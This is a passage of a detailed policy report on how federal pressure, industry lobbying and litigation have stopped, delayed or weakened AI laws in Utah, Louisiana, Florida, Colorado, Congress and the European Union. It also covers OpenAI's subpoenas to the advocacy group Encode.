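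An executive order (Federal Register, 2025) gave the attorney general thirty days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The task force can argue that a law interferes with interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. A state has to pay for its defense even if it wins, but it keeps its law unless a judge rules against it.

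The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, which TechInformed describes as a $42.45 billion fund to build high-speed internet networks. States with "onerous" AI laws would lose their "non-deployment" funds, roughly what remains after a state has paid for its networks. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States* (2025) notes that the White House softened the language of a leaked draft but kept this condition.

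The order also directs other agencies to consider similar conditions for grants they control. A state that already had an unwelcome AI law could qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the money. Such an agreement would dilute the law almost completely, since the attorney general would not enforce it even though its text stayed the same.

The Commerce Department had ninety days to list the onerous laws. The list had to include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may violate the Constitution by forcing companies to disclose information. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both rely mainly on disclosure, so the administration could have listed either one if it was willing to argue that the required disclosures were unconstitutional.

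The order exempts some subjects, including child safety and states' own use of AI. But according to the Federal Register text, these exemptions apply only to the legislation that the White House was to recommend to Congress, not to the lawsuits or the funding conditions. In early 2026, a legislator who proposed a bill to protect children from chatbots therefore could not be sure that the state would avoid a lawsuit or keep its federal funds.

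This uncertainty broadened the threat, because a cautious legislature would avoid anything that might count as onerous. The uncertainty may not have been deliberate. The chief of staff of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, said in February that the agency was trying to narrow the definition. The guidance was due on March 11, but Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026) reported on April 1 that it was still pending. By then, legislators in several states had already had to decide what to do.

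### Utah's HB 286

In January 2026 Representative Doug Fiefia, a first-term Republican, introduced HB 286 in Utah. The bill would have required frontier developers to publish plans for safety and child protection, and protected employees who reported safety concerns. Axios' *Scoop* compared it to California's transparency law. HB 286 is the Republican state bill most similar to the laws that Wiener, Bores and Gounardes sponsored.

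White House officials then spoke to Fiefia several times over about two weeks and urged him not to move the bill forward. A source who described the conversations to Axios said the officials offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable. One official reportedly said that nothing Fiefia could do would satisfy him.

On February 12 the White House put its opposition in writing, in a document sent to the Republican majority leader of the state Senate, although the bill was still in the House. *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) is a single sentence that calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration's AI Agenda." It gives no legal argument and does not mention broadband money.

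HB 286 reached the House floor, where Fiefia described a teenager who, he said, had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. The House majority leader, Casey Snider, then moved to "circle" the bill, or set it aside. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* reports that the motion came days after the memo and that the bill never got a final vote. The House speaker, Mike Schultz, said that lawmakers would keep studying it and that he understood the administration's concerns.

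The evidence that pressure changed the outcome is stronger for HB 286 than for any part of the RAISE Act. The White House's request is public and dated, it came shortly before the bill stalled, and the outcome is what the White House wanted. Melissa McKay, policy director of the Child First Policy Center in Utah, told Axios that the memo had "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it." However, the bill was defeated outright rather than diluted. The White House had called it unfixable, which left its sponsor no concessions to offer.

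Other explanations are possible. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Utah's legislature ended its session on March 6 without passing any of several AI bills. Legislators may have had doubts about AI legislation in general, or the White House may have made them nervous about all of the bills. McKay supported regulation, so she had a reason to blame the memo. But Schultz's own statement shows that the administration's view mattered to the leader of the House.

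The bill failed even though its supporters also applied pressure and had professional help. The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* found that Encode gave Fiefia's campaign $10,000 on January 14, shortly before he introduced HB 286. Encode also paid for polling and for mass text messages urging Utahns to contact their representatives. Another advocacy group, the Secure AI Project, helped commission the polling and hired a former Republican speaker of the Utah House to lobby.

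Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about White House officials pressing legislators in Utah and elsewhere to abandon AI bills, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*. The memo stopped Fiefia's bill for a year, but he told Bloomberg Government that he expected to try again, perhaps with a stronger one. He later won his primary for the state Senate.

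### Louisiana and Florida

Louisiana legislators said they shelved AI bills because of an explicit threat to federal funding. They had proposed nearly twenty for the session that began in March 2026. By the end of that month, six legislators had confirmed that they were shelving seven of the bills, according to Louisiana Illuminator's *Louisiana scraps some, but not all, AI proposals after Trump threats*.

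Representative Vincent Cox, a Republican, withdrew two bills after Governor Jeff Landry's office asked him to. One would have made employers disclose their use of AI, and the other would have protected musicians from AI copies of their voice or likeness. He said he still liked the bills but would not put rural broadband at risk. Senator Jay Luneau, a Democrat, gave the same reason for dropping a bill on how health insurers use AI. Legislators rarely explain so plainly why they dropped a bill, and these two had nothing obvious to gain by admitting they had given in.

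The governor's role is less certain. His communications director would not say whether Landry had asked legislators to withdraw bills over the broadband money. The Pelican Institute, a conservative think tank that works closely with Landry, had publicly urged legislators to withdraw them because it thought regulation would slow American companies competing with China. The Senate president, Cameron Henry, had spoken to the White House twice by phone, but he also mentioned concerns about disrupting technology that hospitals and other businesses already used. Some of the seven bills might have failed anyway.

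A bipartisan group of five lawmakers kept working on at least six other bills, on subjects such as AI in political advertisements and chatbots that offer mental health support. By then, only three AI bills had passed a floor vote in either chamber. All three dealt with sexual images of children and passed unanimously. They may have moved because the White House had published a policy paper on March 20 in which it accepted that states could protect children. But one of the shelved bills would have limited how chatbots interact with children, so some doubt remained despite the paper.

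None of the Louisiana bills described in these reports would have required safety plans, incident reports or audits from frontier developers. The case shows that a threat to withhold money can stop AI legislation, including bills quite different from those that most worry AI companies. It doesn't show how a committed AI safety advocate would respond. Cox and Luneau had to weigh fairly narrow bills against broadband for a whole state, and many legislators would have made the same choice.

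Democrats have given way to threats of this kind too. In June 2025 California Assemblywoman Tasha Boerner dropped a bill requiring internet providers to offer a $15 plan because she learned it might cost the state $1.86 billion in BEAD funds, Broadband Breakfast reported. But Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump issued his executive order. A Democratic governor can gain popularity at home by defying Trump, whereas Republican legislators depend on many of the same voters and donors as he does.

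Florida House Speaker Daniel Perez was able to stop an "AI Bill of Rights" on his own, although Republican Governor Ron DeSantis backed it and the state Senate passed it in early March 2026. Axios reported that Perez refused to bring the bill up for a vote and said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws. A related House bill, which would have required parental consent before minors used certain chatbots, had sat in committee for almost two months.

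Brad Carson, the co-founder of Public First, told Bloomberg Government that people at "a choke point in politics, get cowed and intimidated." As speaker, Perez held such a position, but he may not have been intimidated. He said he preferred to let the federal government take the lead, and there is no public record of anyone threatening him. He may have agreed with the president, though the bill's supporters lose either way.

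Other Republican states did pass AI laws. Indiana barred health providers from relying only on automated systems to process claims. Texas had enacted a law in 2025 that, among other things, makes state agencies tell people when they are dealing with AI on a government website. The law's sponsor, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, said he was not particularly worried about the White House review. He thought states did best when they banned specific uses of AI rather than legislating for what it could do in theory. That approach leaves little room for the rules AI safety advocates want, which deal mostly with disasters that have not happened yet.

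### The industry's part in the White House campaign

The federal pressure on Utah and Louisiana is well documented, but the industry's part in it is not. AI companies wanted much of what the White House was demanding. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Senate in May 2025 that he could hardly imagine complying with fifty different sets of rules. Bloomberg Government reported that much of the technology industry favored a federal crackdown on state regulation. The Louisiana Illuminator noted that the leaders of AI companies had made large contributions to Trump.

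None of this shows that a company asked for the Utah memo or chose the states where the White House intervened, and the reporting on HB 286 names no company that did. The fact that a company and the White House share a goal is weak evidence that the company made a request. A contribution to a president with many other concerns is even weaker evidence.

The administration also had its own reasons. In the order, Trump described AI as a race with America's adversaries and complained that states were forcing "ideological bias" into models. He may have believed both things without lobbyists' help. Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists mostly assist officials who already agree with them. If so, the industry may have helped the White House act on its own views, and there would be no single industry request to find.

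HB 286 is therefore good evidence that the industry's political allies can defeat a safety bill, but much weaker evidence that companies can get the White House to defeat one.

### Preemption in Congress

The White House relied on an executive order partly because Congress had refused to act. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, suggested a ban on state AI regulation, and Republicans tried to put a ten-year ban into Trump's tax and spending bill. They later revised it so that only states that held off on regulating AI could receive certain subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) describes how the ban failed.

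A majority of Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to Congress to oppose the ban. Parents who had lost children to online harms also campaigned against it. Cruz tried to save the ban by negotiating with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect her state's law against AI copies of musicians' voices. Their compromise would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws on children and performers. Blackburn then withdrew her support and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in moving to strike the whole provision. The Senate struck it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1.

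The margin makes the Senate look more united than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban, and he said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the ban, also said that just hours earlier it had looked as if the ban might survive. Once the deal collapsed, senators had little reason to go on record supporting an unpopular measure that was going to lose.

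The defeat still shows that industry support and a friendly president were not enough to pass the ban. The ban threatened the powers of Republican governors and a Tennessee music law, so it drew opposition from people with no particular interest in frontier AI. But five months later the administration revived the link to broadband money in its executive order, which did not need a vote.

Congress has since considered narrower proposals. The table lists the main federal attempts, other than the executive order, to displace state AI laws. It draws on Brown and O'Brien, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and Broadband Breakfast.

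| Date | Proposal | Effect on state laws | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium in the tax and spending bill | Ten-year ban on AI regulation, later a condition for some federal subsidies | Removed by the Senate |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft | Three-year ban on laws specifically regulating how companies develop AI models | Its lead authors introduced a narrower bill in July |
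| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement | Would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a House bill | Would bar new state duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | Not enacted; changes under discussion |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led work on both House proposals. Trahan's office said in an explanatory document that the representatives' June draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. In return, the draft would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violating its safety requirements. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules.

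Obernolte and Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it includes independent audits, which the sponsors in California and New York had given up. One strict federal law that preempts state laws could do more for safety than several mild state ones. But Congress could set a weak standard, or later weaken a strong one, and states could no longer go beyond it. Carson called the June draft a "generational mistake" because it would turn a minimum into a maximum.

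Safety advocates also put pressure on Trahan. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that Carson heads, began advertising in Massachusetts in the week of the June draft, urging her to oppose any ban on state AI laws. On November 19 she published a summary of the FRONTIER Act that called for what her critics had wanted, "floor preemption," under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. The advertisements may have mattered less than the election two weeks earlier, when Democrats won the House, which improved her bargaining position. She had also said in June that the draft might change in response to comments.

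Under a federal floor, someone would also have to decide whether a state law was more protective overall if, for example, it demanded faster incident reports than the federal law but no audits. That decision could determine whether the RAISE Act survives.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. At the end of November, Congress still had not passed a law preempting state AI rules. The Democratic House that meets in January will have more reason to protect strong state laws, though Trump can veto whatever it passes.

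### OpenAI's subpoenas

The Utah and Louisiana cases involved pressure on elected officials. In August 2025, while California legislators were debating SB 53, OpenAI used a lawsuit to demand documents from some of the bill's supporters. One evening a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from the company to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, which had three full-time employees at the time, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025).

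The subpoenas were part of a lawsuit Elon Musk had brought against OpenAI over its plan to restructure as a for-profit business. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and OpenAI suspected that Musk or another competitor was behind some of its critics. Calvin said Musk had never funded or spoken to Encode.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the list of nine requests. *OpenAI #15*, a commentary by thezvi that is very critical of the company, reproduces the list in full. Several requests fit OpenAI's stated reason, such as those for records of Musk's donations to Encode or his part in founding it. Others went much further, asking for the identity of every Encode funder, with amounts and dates, for all documents about OpenAI's governance, and for "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI."

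That last request mentioned coordination with Musk but was not limited to it, so it would have covered Calvin's private messages with California legislators. The messages would have shown OpenAI, which was itself trying to change the bill, how the bill's supporters were negotiating.

OpenAI sent similar demands to the Midas Project, a watchdog group, and to its founder, Tyler Johnston, in Oklahoma. Johnston had organized an open letter about OpenAI's restructuring but said he had no part in Musk's lawsuit. He said the company had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. That subpoena did not mention SB 53, which suggests the bill was not OpenAI's only concern.

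Kwon replied that subpoenas were a routine way to gather facts, and that Encode had invited questions about its funding by joining the case. He said lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate a narrower set. According to Kwon, a deputy delivered the papers because deputies often work part-time for firms that serve legal documents, and someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange the delivery. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only commented on how to align the bill with other standards.

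The changes OpenAI sought in its comments would have weakened the bill considerably. In a letter to Newsom's office, it asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the EU's code of practice for AI. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from key requirements. OpenAI therefore had a motive to distract the bill's supporters, but that does not prove that distraction was the purpose. Its lawyers may simply have asked for everything they could think of.

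Some people inside OpenAI were also uncomfortable with the subpoenas. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reported that Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that OpenAI should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one."

The subpoenas produced very little. Encode objected and refused to hand over its communications about SB 53, and Calvin said that OpenAI never responded. Kwon confirmed that Calvin's lawyer had denied having some of the material and had refused to discuss other parts. Kwon also confirmed that the period for gathering evidence had closed. Newsom signed SB 53 in September. A jury later threw out Musk's lawsuit, according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*.

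Encode also remained active, and was paying for polling and text messages in Utah a few months later. But Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life, and he didn't disclose its full extent until SB 53 was law because he didn't want to distract from the bill. A group that spends August answering a subpoena has less time to help legislators with research and drafting, and a legislator who learns that a company has demanded a group's messages with legislators may be more careful about what to put in writing.

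OpenAI's request for all communications about SB 53 was far broader than its dispute with Musk required, and it burdened a small group at a critical time. That is enough to call it an abuse of the process whatever the motive, though no one has proven that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. The episode could also have frightened groups that never received a subpoena, and they would have had no reason to say so publicly.

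### Visa bans on European figures

The U.S. government has also punished people involved in technology regulation abroad. In December 2025 the State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans. The best known was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner and a main architect of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The other four led organizations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the five of trying to make American platforms censor views they disliked.

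The dispute concerned online platforms, not AI safety, and Breton's work on the EU's AI Act was not the stated reason for the US entry ban. He had left the Commission more than a year earlier, so the ban could only warn officials who still had decisions to make. The Commission enforces both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act's rules for the most capable models, and its staff could reasonably wonder whether strict enforcement of either might one day keep them out of the United States.

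## Pressure after a law has passed: Colorado and the European Union

Erosion after enactment is the weakening of a law at any time after it passes. Opponents of an AI law can seek amendments, looser rules or a smaller enforcement budget. The press and the public follow these steps less closely than a final vote, but companies that expect to bear the law's costs keep lobbying.

Pressure after a law has passed takes four main forms: delay, narrowing, non-enforcement and repeal. Narrowing removes some of a law's duties or reduces the number of companies, products or decisions it covers. Non-enforcement leaves the text in place, but the responsible official doesn't act on it. Repeal removes the text, sometimes replacing it with a weaker law. A single amendment delayed and narrowed New York's RAISE Act three months after Governor Hochul signed it. Colorado's AI Act went through all four, and no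 regulator ever applied it.

Baumgartner and colleagues found that defending the existing policy was one of the best predictors of success in lobbying. Supporters of a signed law may have less of this advantage until its duties begin. Before then, no company has paid to comply and no member of the public has benefited, so few people would lose anything they already have if the law changed.

### Colorado's AI Act

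Colorado's legislature passed SB 24-205 in May 2024, four weeks after it was introduced. The law covered "algorithmic discrimination," meaning unlawful discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, insurance or medical care. It had little to do with catastrophic risk, but it is a useful case because it was the first broad state AI law and its opponents had two years to try to weaken it.

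According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. The law presumed a business had done so if it ran a risk-management program, completed an impact assessment, reviewed each system every year, and reported any discrimination it discovered to the attorney general within 90 days. Businesses also had to tell people when AI played a substantial part in a decision about them, and let them correct wrong data and appeal the decision.

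Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the bill "with reservations." Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports that the Consumer Technology Association and other industry groups had asked him to reject it. In his signing letter, he invited industry leaders and others to "fine tune the provisions" before the law was due to take effect on February 1, 2026.

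Polis, who made his fortune from online flower and greeting-card businesses, had his own reasons to sympathize with them. Interviewed for *Inside the Lobbying Blitz Over Colorado's AI Law* (Lima-Strong, 2025), Jesse Paul of *The Colorado Sun* described him as an ally of the technology industry. Paul also thought technology companies had a fair complaint about being left out when legislators wrote the law. But they knew about the bill. Lobbying records in FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) show that a firm working for the security company ADT registered to amend it nine days after its introduction, and that Amazon's lobbyists were monitoring it.

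### The August 2025 special session

Legislators tried and failed to amend the law in their regular session in early 2025, and a last-minute attempt to postpone it also failed. Polis then added the law to the agenda of a special session on the state budget, which opened on August 21. Paul's colleague Taylor Dolven counted 127 groups, many from the technology and health care industries, that paid lobbyists to influence legislators on the subject. Google, Amazon, Verizon, PayPal, Salesforce and Airbnb all had people at the Capitol.

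One of the two main proposals was a bill from Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, the original law's main sponsor. It would have cut some reporting duties and shifted some of the burden between developers and the businesses using their systems. The other, from a bipartisan group in the House, was much weaker. It would have removed many of the duties and relied mostly on existing consumer protection and discrimination law. Smaller technology companies and some venture capital investors supported the House bill, and people at the Capitol believed the governor's office did too.

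Rodriguez controlled the Senate, so the House bill soon failed. Consumer groups, unions and the smaller companies reached a tentative deal on Rodriguez's bill. The largest companies complained that they had been excluded, and the deal collapsed. One of the hardest issues was joint and several liability, under which an injured person can collect the full damages from any one of the companies at fault.

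By then many technology companies had stopped asking for amendments. They considered Rodriguez's bill worse than the law it would have amended, and wanted only a delay. Rodriguez also came to favor a delay, partly because he had learned that he didn't fully understand how state agencies used AI. The legislature moved the law's start date to June 30, 2026 and changed nothing else.

The five-month delay moved the law's start date from the middle of the 2026 regular session to after it, which gave opponents a full session to rewrite the law before anyone had to obey it. According to Paul, Polis was also hoping that Congress would ban state AI laws so that he would not have to deal with the problem.

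### A lawsuit and a replacement

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing, among other things, that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague. Two weeks later the Justice Department asked to join the case. It claimed that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that the department had never intervened in a case against a state AI law before.

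The defendant was Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, a Democrat who had opposed a federal ban on state AI laws but disliked how the state had written this one. He joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the case and enforcement of the law. On April 27 a magistrate judge granted the request, although no judge had found anything wrong with the law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that companies would face no penalty or investigation for anything they did up to two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request to block the law.

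Four days later Rodriguez introduced SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the original law. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14. The original law had passed the Senate 28 to 7 and the House 41 to 22. Rodriguez was again the lead sponsor, and both of the original law's House sponsors, Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel, also put their names on the new bill.

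The table sets the 2024 duties beside those in the signed text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and businesses using AI | None beyond existing discrimination law |
| Risk program, impact assessment, annual review | Expected of businesses using AI | None |
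| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None |
| Developers' information for business customers | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation after a decision against someone | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Chance to fix a violation before a lawsuit | No general right, but a defense for some companies that found and fixed problems | 60 days until 2030, except for knowing or repeated violations |
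| Start date | February 1, 2026, later June 30, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The new law keeps most individual rights but drops most of the duties to look for problems across a whole system. This matters because discrimination is often invisible in a single case. A rejected job applicant can find out that software scored the application and can correct a wrong employment date. But if the software rejects people over fifty twice as often as everyone else, the applicant can't see that pattern, though an impact assessment might have revealed it.

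Some parts of the replacement are stronger than the original law. A human reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and must look at the available evidence, not simply defer to the software. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes that the new law also eliminated conditional exemptions for some federally regulated companies. Companies can no longer use contracts to shift liability for their own discriminatory use of these systems onto their business partners.

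The repeal takes effect only on January 1, 2027, so the 2024 duties seem to have been in legal effect from June 30, 2026. Nobody enforced them. Weiser had confirmed that he would not enforce them that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

### Who weakened the law

Colorado meets most of the conditions for attributing a weaker law to industry pressure. Both versions of the law are public, the second requires less than the first, and companies had asked for changes for two years. CFO Dive notes that the new law removed every reference to algorithmic discrimination, the term xAI had attacked.

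However, the lawsuit came too late to have started the rewrite. A task force Polis convened worked on a new framework for six months, which puts its start in late 2025, months before xAI sued. The Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* credits the task force with many of the bill's provisions. The suit may still have convinced hesitant legislators to support the rewrite, since they could now expect an expensive fight with the federal government if they kept the old law. The approaching end of the session would also have hurried them.

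Polis's own opinion explains a good deal of what happened in Colorado. He had wanted a weaker law from the day he signed this one, and he called the special session and convened the task force. His case looks more like lobbying as Hall and Deardorff describe it, in which lobbyists help an ally, than like an advocate giving in to a threat. Rodriguez's case is better evidence of how pressure affects advocates. He had the power to stop a repeal in the Senate and used it against the House bill in August 2025, but nine months later he sponsored a law that, like that bill, relied on existing discrimination law.

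He may have decided that his first law was unworkable. The Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* defends the new one as protecting consumers without being onerous for business. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) objects that the bill removed many important safety and testing requirements. Both claims can be true. Legislators in 2024 wrote duties for thousands of hospitals, landlords and employers in four weeks. Some of those duties probably needed revision, but that doesn't explain why the replacement has no testing requirement.

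The concession did not end the federal campaign. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a new federal proposal still singled out the Colorado law, two months after the legislature had voted to repeal it. In October, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described xAI's suit as still ongoing.

### Lobbying over the rules

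The replacement also left details for the attorney general to settle by January 1, 2027. Weiser published draft rules in October 2026 and held a hearing on October 26. That day, Crenshaw (2026) argued for looser rules on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*.

The most important dispute is over when software counts as having influenced a decision, because the law applies only if it did. Under the draft, if a loan officer looks at a program's recommendation to reject an applicant and then rejects the applicant, the state presumes that the program influenced the decision. The bank can rebut this by showing, for example, that the officer independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since a careful officer and an accurate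 program will often agree. The objection is correct, but only the bank has the records that would show how the officer decided. If the applicant had to prove influence, a bank could avoid most of the law by having an employee approve each result.

The Chamber also wants companies to disclose only the categories of their data sources, such as "public records," instead of naming the sources. It argues that the statute doesn't require names, but the statute lists "types, categories, and sources" separately, so the draft rule has a reasonable basis in the text. The Chamber is more persuasive when it complains that a company can't always trace where a data broker got its information.

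Finally, the Chamber asked that the duties under the rules begin no earlier than twelve months after the final version is published. That would push them to about the end of 2027, almost two years after the original law was due to start. Weiser said only that he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The Chamber considers this too vague to rely on, and for the public it is a promise to enforce the rules only in part. EPIC and two other consumer groups pressed for stronger rules at the same hearing.

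The budget limits enforcement too. For the fiscal year ending in June 2027, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the new law, assuming the department would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The law applies for only half of that year, but it covers employers, lenders, schools and landlords across the state.

### Europe's fight over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act concerns frontier developers much more than Colorado's law does. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament added some, and in June 2023 it voted to require the developers of all "foundation models" to reduce risks.

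In November 2023, with negotiations almost finished, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for these models with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. Mistral, a Paris start-up, and Aleph Alpha, a German company, had been making a similar case that the EU should regulate the uses of AI instead of the models. Mistral had an unusually good connection to the French government through its adviser and shareholder Cédric O, a former digital minister.

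The governments had their own motive, since they wanted European companies that could compete with American ones, but industry also lobbied heavily. Corporate Europe Observatory, a watchdog group that analyzes the EU's records of officials' meetings, found that more than four-fifths of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry.

The three governments did not get what they asked for. The December 2023 deal requires every developer of a general-purpose model to provide technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's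 threshold.

This was narrower than Parliament's position because it exempted most developers from the safety duties. It probably exempted every European model then on the market. But negotiators had been discussing a tiered system since October, before the three governments circulated their paper, so the paper can't fully explain the change.

### The code of practice

The act describes the duties for general-purpose models only briefly, so the Commission's AI Office organized the drafting of a code of practice to explain them in detail. Independent experts led the work, and almost a thousand people and organizations took part. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply with the law.

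Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained in 2025 that model developers had received separate workshops with the experts, while civil society groups had much less opportunity to speak. The experts' need to know what developers could do could explain the workshops, but private access also lets developers' objections succeed without an answer from the other side. Between the second and third drafts, large-scale discrimination moved from the list of risks that every signatory had to assess to a list of risks that signatories could choose to consider.

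The final code, published in July 2025, still covered the risks that most concern AI safety advocates. Signatories have to assess whether their models could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, carry out major cyberattacks, manipulate people on a large scale or escape human control. In many cases they also have to bring in outside evaluators, a requirement that California and New York had dropped from their bills. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

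### The digital omnibus

The act's largest set of duties covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure. Companies must manage risks, keep records, ensure human oversight and show that a system meets the law's requirements before selling it. These duties are similar in subject to Colorado's but stricter.

In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, publicly asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years, for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman answered that there would be no pause and no grace period. Four months later the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems as part of its "digital omnibus," a package of amendments to simplify EU technology law.

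Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May 2026, after a disagreement over regulated products had delayed the talks, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament adopted the final text on June 16 (European Parliament, 2026), and the Council followed on June 29. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives July 27 as the day it took effect, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

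| Duties | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission enforcement against those developers | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The omnibus mostly delayed parts of the AI Act. It also narrowed the Act by moving AI built into machines mainly under the EU's machinery rules, because legislators thought the two laws overlapped, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. But it added two prohibited practices, one of them aimed at "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, concludes that they rolled back nothing already in force.

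### Were the standards late?

The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that the new dates were meant to ensure that standards and other support were in place first. For example, the act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, but leaves the methods for measuring this to the standards. The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, and the European standards bodies missed that date by a wide margin. Many national governments were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules.

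This is a good argument for some delay. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without a standard, it can still comply, but it has to work out how and risk a regulator disagreeing. A large company can more easily afford the lawyers for this than a small one. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* adds that work on the standards is continuing, so the postponement did not end the effort to carry out the law.

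The argument fits the Commission's proposal better than the law that resulted. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have started the duties for high-risk uses six months after the Commission confirmed that the necessary support was available, and no later than December 2027. Parliament and the Council fixed the date at December 2027, even if the standards are finished early. However, fixed dates make planning easier and prevent companies from lobbying the Commission to withhold its confirmation.

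Industry also helped write the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half the members of the main European committee on AI standards came from companies or consultancies. No one has shown that they slowed the work, and technical standards usually depend on industry experts. But if a law's start date depends on such a committee, companies have some control over when it takes effect.

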